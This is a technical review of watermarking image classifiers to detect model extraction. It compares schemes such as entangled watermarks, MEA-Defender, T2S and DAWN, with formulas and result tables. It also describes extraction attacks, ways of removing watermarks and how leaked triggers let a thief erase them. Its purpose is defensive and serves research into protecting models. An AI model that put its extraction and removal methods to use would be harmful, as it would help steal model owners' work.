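# Static and dynamic model watermarks against extraction: resistance to adaptive attacks and the cost of updates

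## What a watermark can do against model extraction, and what "static" and "dynamic" mean

Model watermarking hides a mark in a machine-learning model, or in its answers, so that the owner can later show that another model derives from it. The idea comes from the hidden patterns that publishers use to identify images and audio files, and researchers began applying it to neural networks around 2017. One use is to protect companies that sell access to a model but keep it on their own servers. Customers send inputs, or queries, through an application programming interface (API) and get answers back. They never see the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

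Keeping a model's parameters private stops customers from copying the file, but it does much less to stop them from copying what the model can do, because its answers are good training data for another model.

### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction means training a copy of a model, called a surrogate model, on the original's answers to queries. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, describes the usual procedure. The attacker gathers suitable unlabelled inputs, sends them to the target model, and trains the surrogate on the resulting input-output pairs.

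Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2022), in *Seeds Don't Lie*, did this to their own models. They trained 20 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They sent each classifier 25,000 images and recorded its answers. To make the surrogate, they trained a new network with a similar architecture on those answers.

The surrogates also copied some of their originals' mistakes. The 20 originals differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training, yet each made some mistakes of its own. On nearly 10% of the test images, one original was wrong while the other 19 were right. In about a sixth of those cases, the surrogate of the model that erred gave the same wrong answer. Watermarking relies on this kind of inheritance, since a surrogate that learns some accidental oddities from the answers it is trained on may also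 learn deliberate ones.

The number of queries an attacker needs depends on what the API returns. *DynaMarks* (Chakraborty, Xing and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work which found that an attacker who sees a probability for every class needs 50 to 100 times fewer queries than one who sees only the winning class. Boenisch distinguishes attackers who want to reproduce the target closely, including its errors, from those who only want a model that is good at the same task. A watermark in a classifier usually consists of deliberate errors, so the second kind of attacker loses nothing by dropping it.

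For language models, extraction is usually called distillation, and the surrogate is called the student. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) treats "distillation attack" and "model extraction attack" as synonyms. Distillation can also mean the common, innocent practice of training a small model on a larger one's outputs to save computing. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026). MeriTalk reported the agencies' allegation that the companies had taken billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

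### Evidence after the theft

Every watermark depends on a secret key, which determines where and how the mark appears and is needed to check for it. In many schemes for classifiers, the mark is a trigger set, a group of inputs with secretly chosen answers that are normally wrong. To verify a suspect model, the owner sends it the trigger inputs and measures how often it gives the chosen answers, which is called the watermark success rate. A model that never learned from the owner's answers should score about as well as guessing, while a surrogate should score far higher.

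Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, put the general idea in symbols. The watermarked model is $M_w = g(M, W, K)$, where $M$ is the original model, $W$ the watermark, $K$ the secret key and $g$ the embedding procedure. Two conditions should hold:

$$f_{M_w}(x) \approx f_M(x), \qquad h\big(f_{M_w}(x_w),\, y_w\big) = 1$$

The first condition means that the marked model answers inputs $x$ much as the unmarked one would. The second means that its answer to a trigger input $x_w$ passes a check $h$ against the secret answer $y_w$. Both conditions concern the owner's own model. To protect against extraction, the owner also needs the check to succeed on a surrogate $M'$ that somebody else trained, using queries and methods of their own choosing. The formula leaves out this third condition, which accounts for much of the subject's difficulty.

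Watermarks do not prevent copying. Boenisch doubts that owners can rule out theft, since a model must reveal some information to be useful to customers, and presents the watermark as a way to recognise stolen copies afterwards. Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, call ownership verification "a weak form of protection" because the owner must already know or suspect that a copy is in use and must have some access to it. The owner therefore cannot verify a surrogate that a company trains and runs only on internal work. Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, explicitly exclude this case from their threat model.

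A watermark can still be useful as evidence. Lederer and colleagues point out that the rights holder generally bears the burden of proof in disputes over models, and a secret pattern of wrong answers is hard to explain without copying. Some schemes also mark each customer's queries differently, so the owner can tell which account supplied the copy's training data.

### What a good watermark must do

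Researchers have proposed long lists of requirements for watermarks, and the names vary so much that Lederer and colleagues compiled a table of synonyms. In most cases, four requirements determine whether a watermark works against extraction.

The watermark must leave the model accurate for honest customers, though how much error is tolerable depends on the product. DAWN, the scheme of Szyller and colleagues, deliberately gives wrong answers to a small share of queries. It does not distinguish thieves from honest users, so every customer gets wrong answers at the same rate. Chakraborty and colleagues object that even rare false answers can be unacceptable in malware detection or cancer diagnosis. Their scheme, DynaMarks, shifts some probability between classes and is meant to preserve prediction accuracy.

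The watermark must also pass into the surrogate. Chakraborty and colleagues explain why many early designs fail to do this. Suppose the owner trains a classifier of road signs to label certain abstract pictures "stop". An attacker who wants a road-sign classifier sends pictures of road signs, not the abstract pictures, so the surrogate's training data contains nothing about them. Lederer and colleagues found that, of the schemes in their review that owners can check through an API, only two were designed to withstand extraction. They judged the others not reliably robust against it.

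The watermark must also resist removal. Szyller and colleagues require that an attacker be unable to remove it without making the surrogate too inaccurate to be useful. The common removal methods Boenisch lists include fine-tuning (further training on other data), pruning (deleting parameters that contribute little) and distilling the surrogate again. How well they work depends on what the attacker knows, which Boenisch grades from merely suspecting that a watermark exists to having part of the trigger set. Between these levels is the adaptive attacker, the most relevant one for a long-running service, who knows the watermarking method but not the key and tailors the attack to that method.

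The fourth requirement protects other people. A test must not accuse a model that its maker trained honestly, and the rate at which it does so is the false-positive rate. Boenisch shows how this pulls against detection with a deliberately absurd scheme in which verification always reports a match: it would catch every thief and accuse everyone else too. For trigger sets, Szyller and colleagues calculate how likely a match by luck is. Let the trigger set $T$ contain $|T|$ inputs, let the classifier have $m$ classes, and let the test tolerate a share $e$ of mismatches. If an unrelated model hits each secret answer with probability $1/m$, it passes with probability

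$$P = \sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor e|T| \rfloor} \binom{|T|}{i} \left(\frac{m-1}{m}\right)^{i} \left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{|T|-i}$$

With 256 classes, 70 trigger inputs and a tolerance of 80%, the owner's test flags a suspect model if it matches on only 14 of the inputs. The chance that an unrelated model reaches 14 matches is below $2^{-64}$, less than one in ten billion billion. A surrogate can therefore lose most of the watermark and still be detected.

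That figure depends on the assumption of uniform guessing, which Szyller and colleagues make for simplicity, but independently trained models do not err uniformly. Two classifiers trained on similar photographs may both mistake the same blurred cat for a dog, and a trigger set full of such plausible errors would make both look like copies. Shams and colleagues guard against this by training independent models as a control group alongside simulated surrogates, then keeping the test inputs on which the two groups differ most. An owner who expects to defend the result before a court or an arbitrator would want some such control with any scheme, since the formula alone cannot show how unrelated models behave on the actual trigger inputs.

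### Three meanings of "dynamic"

The literature uses "static" and "dynamic" in three different ways, and papers seldom warn the reader which one they mean.

Zhao and colleagues' survey defines a static watermark as one that goes into the model during training and stays the same for the model's life, and a dynamic watermark as one the owner can update over time. These are the relevant definitions for an owner deciding whether to set a watermark once or keep changing it.

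In the titles of DAWN and DynaMarks, "dynamic" refers to when the mark is applied. Both schemes leave the protected model's training unchanged and alter its answers as the API serves them. The secret that controls these alterations can stay the same for years. DAWN decides whether to falsify an answer by combining the query with a secret key specific to the model, and the same query must always get the same answer, whoever sends it. DynaMarks draws new random numbers for the answers it alters, but the secret parameters that control the draw are fixed inputs to the procedure.

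The oldest sense of "static" and "dynamic" concerns how the owner reads the watermark. In *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021), a watermark is static if the owner can read it directly from the network's weights, and dynamic if it shows only in the model's behaviour on specially crafted inputs. Sun, Liu and colleagues mention this division when discussing earlier surveys in *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023). Shams and colleagues use it, and *Reversible Quantization Index Modulation for Static Deep Neural Network Watermarking* (2023) still does.

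Confusing these meanings has practical consequences. In the oldest sense, a static watermark is nearly worthless against extraction, because the surrogate has its own weights and the attacker never touched the owner's. An older paper that dismisses static watermarks for this reason doesn't help a reader decide whether to change a secret key. The term "dynamic" can mislead too. Zhao and colleagues give DAWN and DynaMarks as their two examples of watermarks that change over time, and write that DAWN continuously updates its mark in response to likely attackers. According to its designers, however, DAWN does not single out attackers. The key stays the same, but each customer's trigger set grows, because a customer who sends more queries receives more falsified answers, and the owner can register the longer list.

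### Two separate choices

Designing a watermark involves two separate decisions. The first is where to place the mark. A weight watermark is trained into the protected model's parameters, while a response watermark alters the model's answers before they are returned and leaves the parameters unchanged. The second is whether to make the watermark static, which here means that its secret stays fixed, or dynamic, which means that the secret changes. Either placement can be static or dynamic, though the four combinations are not equally well developed.

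The classic design puts a fixed secret in the model's weights. One example is entangled watermarks, by Jia and colleagues. The owner trains the model on ordinary and watermark data together so that it relies on the same internal features for both. An attacker who asks only ordinary questions should then pick up part of the watermark too. Chakraborty and colleagues report that this training takes about twice as much computation as training an unmarked model, and that accuracy suffers badly if the owner chooses the training settings carelessly.

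DAWN and DynaMarks both combine a fixed secret with marked responses.

An owner who watermarks a model's text responses, for example, can replace the secret key on a schedule. A key period is the time during which one key is in use. An owner can also hold several keys and pick one at random each time, as in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025). That paper addresses forgery, in which an attacker imitates the watermark to pass off other text as the owner's, and its main experiments do not measure whether a student model retains the mark. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) notes that detection has to cover historical keys, so an owner who changes keys has to keep the old ones.

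The last combination, a changing secret in the weights, has hardly any pure examples. The nearest is the framework of Shams and colleagues. Its mark is the pattern of mistakes that the random seed produced in the protected model, so the owner embeds nothing. The secret is the list of test images that reveal the pattern. When a new attack appears, the owner simulates it, adds the resulting surrogates to the comparison and draws up a new list, without changing the model. Sun and colleagues would classify this as fingerprinting, their term for methods that identify a model without modifying it. Because only the list changes, an attack that blurs the whole pattern damages every list the owner could draw from it. Putting a new secret in the weights themselves would require further training.

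The table shows which of these schemes count as dynamic in each of the three senses. Its first row adds the early method of Uchida and colleagues, who wrote a string of bits into the model's weights.

| Scheme | Secret changes | Mark applied to answers as they are served | Mark read from behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit string in the weights | No | No | No |
| Entangled watermarks | No | No | Yes |
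| DAWN, by Szyller and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| DynaMarks, by Chakraborty and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seed-based test images, by Shams and colleagues | Yes, the list of test images | No | Yes |
| Random choice among several keys | Yes, from one use to the next | Yes | Yes |

### The case for dynamic watermarks, as it stands

Zhao and colleagues give the most direct comparison of the two policies, in a few sentences. They write that static watermarking gives robust protection but "may be vulnerable to long-term adaptive attacks". They consider it suitable for models that rarely change or for settings with lower security requirements. They say dynamic watermarking makes up for this weakness and is ideal for models that change often or operate in highly adversarial settings.

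This view is plausible, because an attacker with months of answers produced under one key has more to study than an attacker whose material becomes outdated every few weeks. But the survey cites no experiment to support the comparison, and it does not say how long "long-term" is or what the attacker does in that time. Its two examples of dynamic schemes, DAWN and DynaMarks, are also unsuitable because neither changes its secret. Their published results are evidence about marking responses instead of weights, and do not show whether a new key every month would have worked better.

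The survey mentions extra computing and more complex implementation as drawbacks of recent "adaptive and robust" techniques, which it treats as a separate category, and not of dynamic watermarks as such. "Adaptive" here describes the watermark, not the attacker. Chakraborty and colleagues report that entangled watermarks, which are static, roughly double the resources needed for training, whereas DynaMarks, which the survey counts as dynamic, adds nothing to training because it is applied when the model answers. Since this difference comes from where each watermark is placed, we can infer little from it about how much work it takes to change a key.

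The original experiments also call for caution because their attackers had limited knowledge of the watermark. Chakraborty and colleagues assume an attacker who knows that the model carries a watermark but not how the procedure works, and who is therefore weaker than an adaptive attacker. The "informed" attacker of Shams and colleagues also knows of the watermark, but not which attacks it was built to withstand. Testing the survey's claim would require giving an attacker who knows the method the same number of queries against a fixed secret and against a changing one, over several key periods. The experimenter would then compare how often the owner still recognises the surrogate and how often the same test flags an unrelated model.

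## Embedding a watermark once, during training

To embed a weight watermark once, an owner chooses trigger inputs and secret answers, trains the model on them alongside the ordinary data, and deposits a dated record of them. The owner later sends the triggers to any model that looks like a copy. The dated record matters because anyone can search a finished model for a few odd answers and claim they are a watermark.

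### The backdoor method, and why copies lose it

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) describes a watermarking scheme that later papers use as a baseline. It relies on a backdoor, a response to particular inputs that someone secretly trains into a model. The inputs that trigger it are 100 abstract images, each assigned a random class, such as "automobile". During training, the owner adds two of these images to every batch of ordinary ones.

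Embedding the watermark during training barely changes accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a model that Adi and colleagues trained this way gave the secret answer to all the triggers and classified 93.81% of the test photographs correctly. An unmarked model classified 93.42% correctly and matched 7% of the triggers by chance. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, the watermark lowered accuracy by a third of a percentage point.

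The owner creates the dated record with cryptographic commitments, by computing a code from each trigger, each secret label and a random string. The code reveals nothing about its contents, and nobody can later match it to different contents. The owner posts these codes on a public bulletin board with a timestamp. In a dispute, the owner reveals the triggers, labels and random strings to a judge, who checks that they match the codes, that the labels are wrong, and that the suspect model gives the secret label for nearly all of the triggers.

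Adi and colleagues designed this method for companies that sell model files, and their removal tests gave the attacker the marked model itself to train further. The watermark is much less likely to survive extraction. In *Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a model trained in the plain way on 100 mislabelled photographs gave the secret answer to all of them. The surrogate extracted from it scored 90.60% on CIFAR-10 but gave the secret answer to none of the photographs. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, depending on the kind of trigger image, between 0% and 19.5% of Adi-style triggers survived extraction from a ResNet, a common image network.

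Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, explain the loss with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer 1 if their sum exceeds 1. The owner adds a watermark: the network should also answer 1 whenever $x_2 = -1$, a value no ordinary customer would send. With $R(z) = \max(0, z)$ and $\sigma$ the function that turns a score into a probability, this network does both jobs:

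$$y = \sigma\big(R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2 + 2) + 1\big)$$

For ordinary inputs the score comes to $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which is correct. At $x_2 = -1$ it comes to $x_1$, so the answer is 1. An attacker who trains on ordinary queries obtains

$$y = \sigma\big(0.96\,R(x_1) + 1.08\,R(x_2) - 1\big)$$

This is almost the same function as the owner's on the inputs the attacker queried. But at $x_2 = -1$ the score is at most $-0.04$, so the answer is 0. The copy has lost the watermark, although the attacker didn't try to remove it. Many networks agree on all ordinary inputs but differ at $x_2 = -1$, and nothing in the attacker's data makes training more likely to produce the owner's version.

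Larger networks make a watermark less likely to carry over to an extracted copy because they process the triggers separately from ordinary inputs. Jia and colleagues trained a network with 32 hidden neurons on handwritten digits and watermarked it using images with a small white square in the corner. These images activated fewer neurons than ordinary digits did, and the neurons were different. An attacker who sends only ordinary digits barely activates the neurons that hold the watermark, so the network's answers carry little information about them.

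### Entangling the triggers with ordinary data

Jia and colleagues address this problem by making the network use the same internal features for triggers and ordinary inputs. The owner takes inputs from a source class, say the digit 1, stamps a small pattern on them, and labels them with an unrelated target class, say 9. Training then pushes the network to represent the stamped 1s much as it represents genuine 9s. An input's representation is the list of activations it produces in one layer, which we can treat as a point in space.

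To measure how mixed two groups of points are, Jia and colleagues use the soft nearest neighbour loss. For $N$ points $x_i$ with group labels $y_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{SNNL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\displaystyle\sum_{j \neq i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / T}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / T}}$$

Each exponential is close to 1 for a nearby point and close to 0 for a distant one, and the temperature $T$ controls how quickly it falls with distance. The denominator sums these values over all of a point's neighbours and the numerator over only those in its own group, so the fraction is the share of the neighbourhood that belongs to the same group. If the two groups form separate clusters, the fraction is near 1 and the loss is near 0. If two groups of equal size mix completely, the fraction is about one half and the loss is about 0.69.

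The owner wants mixing, so the full training loss subtracts this quantity, summed over the layers $l$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(X, Y) - \kappa \sum_{l} \mathrm{SNNL}\big([X_w^{(l)}, X_{c_T}^{(l)}],\, Y',\, T^{(l)}\big)$$

The first term is the usual classification error. In the second, $X_w$ are the triggers, $X_{c_T}$ are genuine inputs of the target class, and $Y'$ marks which inputs belong to each group. The weight $\kappa$ sets the strength of the watermark. Training alternates several ordinary batches, for which $\kappa$ is zero, with one batch that combines triggers and target-class inputs. The second term makes the triggers' cluster, which would otherwise be separate, overlap the target class, so an attacker who queries the model with ordinary 9s also copies features that respond to the triggers.

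Jia and colleagues tested this against an attacker who knew the network's architecture and trained a surrogate on the original training inputs, labelled by the marked model. Across six combinations of dataset and network, surrogates kept 38.4% of the watermark on average, compared with 5.8% for the baseline. These rates exclude the matches an unmarked model makes. The best result was 65.7% on handwritten digits and the worst was 18.7% on CIFAR-10. Even in the worst case, the owner could claim the copy with 95% confidence after just under 100 queries.

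Later measurements of the same scheme on CIFAR-10 differ widely. The results depend a good deal on whether the API returns a probability for every class (soft labels) or only the winning class (hard labels). Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, found that surrogates kept 15% of the triggers with soft labels and 0.6% with hard ones. Kim and colleagues measured 51% and 36%. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, measured over 99% under two extraction attacks. Differences in watermark strength probably explain part of the spread. Jia and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 model had a watermark success rate of only 26% before extraction, whereas Xiao and colleagues made triggers 5% of the training data and reached nearly 100%. The type of trigger also matters. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* reports rates from 8.5% to 69% for entangled watermarks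 on a single architecture. An owner therefore cannot rely on a published survival rate and has to measure it by extracting the actual model.

### Triggers made from ordinary inputs

*MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) also brings triggers closer to the attacker's queries, by combining two inputs from different source classes into each trigger. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the owner crops a picture of a car, pastes it into a picture of an aeroplane and labels the result "bird". The attacker's own queries are likely to contain the same kinds of content as the triggers.

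The training loss has to reconcile several aims:

$$L = \alpha_1 L_{utility} + \alpha_2\big(\beta_1 L_{com} + \beta_2 L_{ver}\big) + \alpha_3 L_{eva}$$

$L_{utility}$ keeps the model good at its job, and $L_{ver}$ trains it to answer "bird" to the triggers. The combination loss $L_{com}$ does the work of entanglement:

$$L_{com} = KL\big(f(x_{wm}), f(x_{s_i})\big) + KL\big(f(x_{wm}), f(x_{s_j})\big)$$

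$KL$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Lowering $L_{com}$ therefore moves the model's output for a trigger $x_{wm}$ towards its outputs for ordinary inputs $x_{s_i}$ and $x_{s_j}$ from the two source classes. This conflicts with $L_{ver}$, since the output should resemble those for a car and an aeroplane but still give "bird" as the label. Fixed weights on the loss terms gave a poor balance, so an optimisation procedure adjusts them during training. The last term, $L_{eva}$, trains the model to classify cars and aeroplanes combined in any other way as "car" or "aeroplane". Adding it reduced the share of such mixtures that the marked model labelled "bird" from 52% to 5%. The higher rate would have made the watermark easy to find by accident.

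Lv and colleagues report that surrogates of their classifiers kept 83% of the watermark on average, and 64% when the attacker used a different architecture on CIFAR-10. Both figures exceed their 30% threshold for calling a model a copy. When they removed parts of the loss, $L_{ver}$ alone gave the surrogate a watermark success rate of 27%, and adding $L_{com}$ raised it to 76%.

The watermark does not survive if the attacker sees only hard labels, a serious gap that Lv and colleagues acknowledge. The scheme alters the shape of the boundaries between classes, and a hard label carries much less information about that shape than a set of probabilities does. Mei and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the results, and got lower rates from the released code than most of the published ones. They cite two published CIFAR-10 figures, 84.40% and 71.05%, as evidence of instability, as if both came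 from identical conditions. That comparison is unfair because the figures come from different networks, but the failed reproduction still counts against the scheme.

Kim and colleagues leave the trigger images alone and enlarge the region around each one. They take ordinary photographs, give them random wrong labels and minimise

$$L(\theta; D_b) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_q|}\sum_{(x,\,y') \in D_q}\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\, y'\big)$$

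Here $D_b$ is the ordinary data, $D_q$ the trigger set and $h_\theta$ the model. For each trigger, the procedure looks for the small change $\delta$ that most weakens the secret answer $y'$, then trains the model to give $y'$ despite that change. This creates a margin around the trigger, a zone in which the model's answer stays the same, so a surrogate that copies the decision boundary imperfectly may still give the secret answer. On CIFAR-10, surrogates gave the secret answer for 82% of the triggers when trained on soft labels and 51% when trained on hard ones. A surrogate with a different architecture did so for 32%.

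Mei and colleagues' scheme, T2S, simulates the theft during training instead of relying on a general idea of what transfers. The owner starts with a conventionally marked model and an unmarked one that stands in for the stolen copy. The copy trains briefly on the marked model's answers. The owner then tests the copy on the triggers, works out how changes in the marked model would have changed the copy's score, and adjusts the marked model accordingly. A few passes through the data are enough. On CIFAR-10, stolen copies kept 99.9% of the triggers when trained on soft labels and 97.6% when trained on hard ones. On CIFAR-100, the hard-label figure was 69%. The attackers in these tests knew that a watermark existed but not what form it took.

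### Measuring entanglement

Researchers spoke of entanglement for years without an agreed measure. Xiao and colleagues propose one. For each layer $l$, average the representations of the triggers into one vector, $u_l$, and those of ordinary inputs into another, $v_l$. In the form that Xiao and colleagues use in their experiments, representation entanglement is

$$\mathcal{RE} = \min_{l} \left| \frac{u_l \cdot v_l}{\lVert u_l\rVert\,\lVert v_l\rVert} \right|$$

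The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Its absolute value is 1 if they lie along the same line and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles). The measure is the smallest value across all layers.

Why orthogonality blocks transfer is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies its input by a table of numbers. An attacker who reconstructs that table from queries can produce only weighted sums of the answers received. If the model's answer to a trigger is at right angles to all of those answers, no weighted sum of them can equal it, however many queries the attacker sends. Xiao and colleagues prove this for the linear case. They then argue by analogy that a single orthogonal layer is enough to stop the transfer in a deep network, which is why they take the minimum. They support this second claim with experiments rather than a proof.

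The experiments mostly support this. Across several watermarks and backdoors, those with higher entanglement had a higher success rate in the surrogate, and the rate fell sharply once entanglement dropped below about 0.3. Even a simple sticker on the image transferred well if its entanglement was high enough. But 0.3 is not a general threshold, because one variant of Xiao and colleagues' own class-feature watermark, which gives a single label to images from many unrelated classes, had an entanglement of 0.04 and still had a 69% success rate in the surrogate.

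The same experiments suggest that the soft nearest neighbour loss lowers accuracy more than is necessary to achieve entanglement. Applied to the class-feature watermark, it raised the entanglement measure from 0.19 to 0.85 but lowered accuracy from 93.7% to 90.1%. A loss that directly maximised the cosine similarity reached 0.92 and kept accuracy at 93.3%.

### What embedding does to accuracy

Papers that introduce a watermark tend to report small losses in accuracy, each on its own network and settings. Xiao and colleagues ran the same test on several schemes, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. Their unmarked models scored 93.55% on CIFAR-10 and 88.12% on ImageNette. The table gives the accuracy of the marked models and the share of triggers that surrogates kept under two extraction attacks. Blend, included for comparison, is an ordinary backdoor with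 very few triggers.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Triggers kept | ImageNette accuracy | Triggers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled watermarks | 91.98% | 99% | 86.42% | 59–60% |
| MEA-Defender | 85.93% | 99% | 74.36% | 68–73% |
| Margin-based | 73.77% | 10% | 76.01% | 0% |
| Blend | 93.55% | 39–43% | 82.59% | No transfer |

Entangled watermarks lower accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues report a drop of over 10% for both MEA-Defender and the margin-based scheme, though their own figures for MEA-Defender show a drop of 13.8 points on ImageNette but only 7.6 on CIFAR-10. They attribute the drops to MEA-Defender's complex loss function and the margin-based scheme's incompatibility with data augmentation, the usual practice of training on slightly altered copies of each image.

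The margin-based row probably makes the scheme look worse than it is. Xiao and colleagues used 10 triggers and describe this as the original setup, but Kim and colleagues used 100. Kim and colleagues' marked model scored 87.81% on CIFAR-10, still about five points below the 93.10% of their plainly watermarked model. Their surrogates scored between 91% and 93%, so the thief got a more accurate model than the owner's customers did.

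T2S also does well here, losing half a point on CIFAR-10 in Mei and colleagues' tests. Nobody has yet tested it in Xiao and colleagues' comparison.

Watermarking can also make a model easier to fool, which test accuracy does not measure. Zhu, Liang and colleagues argue in *Reliable Model Watermarking* that a model that memorises wrong answers learns shortcuts, which link some feature of the input to the wrong class. An attacker trying to get a forbidden image past a filter, for example, can search for small changes to the image that exploit these shortcuts. Zhu and colleagues found such attacks much more successful on watermarked models than on unmarked ones. The attacker needs only an approximation of the trigger. For a spam filter or a malware detector, this vulnerability could matter more than losing a percentage point of accuracy.

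### What the owner can no longer change

Training fixes several choices in the model's parameters, including the triggers, the target class and the strength of the watermark. The trigger choices are the 100 images in Adi and colleagues' scheme, the stamp and its position in entangled watermarks, and the two source classes and the way of combining them in MEA-Defender. The strength depends on weights such as $\kappa$ or $\lambda$ and on the share of triggers in the training data. Changing the triggers, target class or strength means training the model again, at least in part.

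A leak of the triggers does the most harm. Adi and colleagues point out that someone who knows them can retrain a stolen model on them, and Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker can deliberately make a surrogate return the wrong labels for them. How much a partial leak reveals depends on the design. Adi and colleagues drew their images and labels independently, so someone who learns ten of them knows nothing about the other ninety. In entangled watermarks every trigger carries the same stamp, so one example reveals it. MEA-Defender has a similar weakness, since a single picture of a car pasted onto an aeroplane reveals both source classes and most of the method.

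If only the target class leaks, the attacker still has to find the trigger, but with ten classes there are only nine possible pairs of source and target to search instead of 90. Knowing the target may still not be enough to find the trigger. A detection tool that Lv and colleagues ran on a surrogate correctly flagged "bird" as the target class, but the trigger it reconstructed worked on only 10% of inputs, about the rate expected from guessing. The strength settings seem the least sensitive secret because they don't reveal where the watermark is, although Jia and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know them either.

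Checking a suspected copy can leak the triggers, because the owner has to send them to a service run by the suspected thief, who can log them. Adi and colleagues suggest embedding several trigger sets and revealing one per dispute, but a model can hold only so many before its accuracy suffers. They also suggest a cryptographic proof that convinces the verifier without disclosing the triggers. If the triggers do leak, whoever holds a surrogate of that model can train the watermark away, because all its surrogates carry the same one, including those extracted before the leak.

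A frozen watermark can also fail without a leak, when the service around it changes. For example, an owner might slow extraction in a common way, by returning only the predicted class instead of probabilities. If the model were marked with MEA-Defender, surrogates extracted after that change would have no detectable watermark.

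## Marking a classifier's answers at the API

A weight watermark reaches a surrogate only if the model's answers to ordinary queries carry some trace of the triggers, which they often don't. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026), surrogates trained on hard labels matched the 50 triggers no more often than chance on all four datasets. This held for both neural networks and hyperdimensional classifiers, which represent each input as a very long vector. A response watermark avoids this problem by turning some of the attacker's own queries into triggers. The owner returns altered answers to those queries, and the attacker trains the surrogate on them.

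### How DAWN marks a query

DAWN, the scheme of Szyller and colleagues, is a component that sits between the customers and the model. For each query $x$ it computes a keyed hash, a string of 256 bits that looks random to anyone without the secret key $K_w$ but is always the same for the same key and query. The first 128 bits, read as a number, settle whether to mark the query:

$$W(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{HMAC}(K_w, x)[0,127] < r_w \times 2^{128} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

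HMAC is the standard method for computing such a hash. The number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $2^{128}$, so DAWN marks a share $r_w$ of all queries. At $r_w = 0.5\%$, that is one query in 200.

If $W(x) = 1$, the other 128 bits determine how DAWN shuffles the probabilities of the most likely classes. Suppose the model gives 70% to "car", 20% to "truck" and 10% to "ship". The customer might receive 70% for "truck", 20% for "ship" and 10% for "car". The three values stay the same, so the answer looks like any other. Each marked query gets its own shuffle, so an attacker who discovers a few cannot undo the rest. A shuffle can leave the top class in place, and the owner then has to drop that query from the trigger set, because the judge in a dispute checks that every secret answer differs from the model's real one.

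The marked queries, with their wrong answers, become the trigger set of the customer who sent them. Different customers send different queries, so a match between a surrogate and a trigger set also identifies the account that supplied the surrogate's training data. As in Adi and colleagues' scheme, the owner publishes dated commitments, one for the model and one for each customer's trigger set.

An attacker gains little by spreading the queries over several accounts. The hash depends only on the query and the key, so the surrogate learns the same wrong answers whichever account sends the queries. Each account's trigger set is smaller, however, so the owner must raise $r_w$ in proportion to the number of accounts to identify each one with the same confidence. For a classifier of 256 kinds of object, Szyller and colleagues calculate that DAWN could identify 35 colluding accounts while reducing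 accuracy by less than 1%.

Throughout, $K_w$ stays the same, so DAWN's secret is static, contrary to what Zhao and colleagues write. *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) calls DAWN dynamic only because it alters the API's answers, and names it as the first such scheme.

### Tests against two extraction attacks

Szyller and colleagues tested DAWN against two attacks, PRADA and KnockOff, on handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB), CIFAR-10 and photographs of 256 kinds of object (Caltech256). PRADA starts from a small number of real images, generates synthetic variations of them and needs only the top predicted class. KnockOff sends 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large general collection, and uses the full class probabilities to retrain a network pretrained on other images.

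To set $r_w$, the owner uses the formula for lucky matches to find the number of marks needed, then divides it by the number of queries an attacker has to send. For this calculation, Szyller and colleagues assumed a service with a million customers and a test that tolerates 50% mismatches. They wanted confidence above $1 - 2^{-64}$ even if the owner checks a suspect model against every customer's trigger set.

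| Protected model | Attack | Queries | Marks needed | Rate $r_w$ | Surrogate's accuracy | Secret answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small network | PRADA | 25,600 | 109 | 0.426% | 79% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, small network | PRADA | 25,520 | 47 | 0.184% | 61% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | PRADA | 160,000 | 109 | 0.068% | 61% | 71% |
| Traffic signs, large network | KnockOff | 100,000 | 47 | 0.047% | 98% | 100% |
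| CIFAR-10, large network | KnockOff | 100,000 | 109 | 0.109% | 88% | 100% |
| Caltech256, large network | KnockOff | 100,000 | 27 | 0.027% | 72% | 94% |

All six surrogates passed the test. DAWN changed under 0.5% of the answers in every case, and Szyller and colleagues report that customers lost between 0.03% and 0.5% in accuracy. The figure for the surrogate of the large traffic-sign network is uncertain, because the main results give 100% but the removal tests start from 73%. Both are well above the 50% needed to pass.

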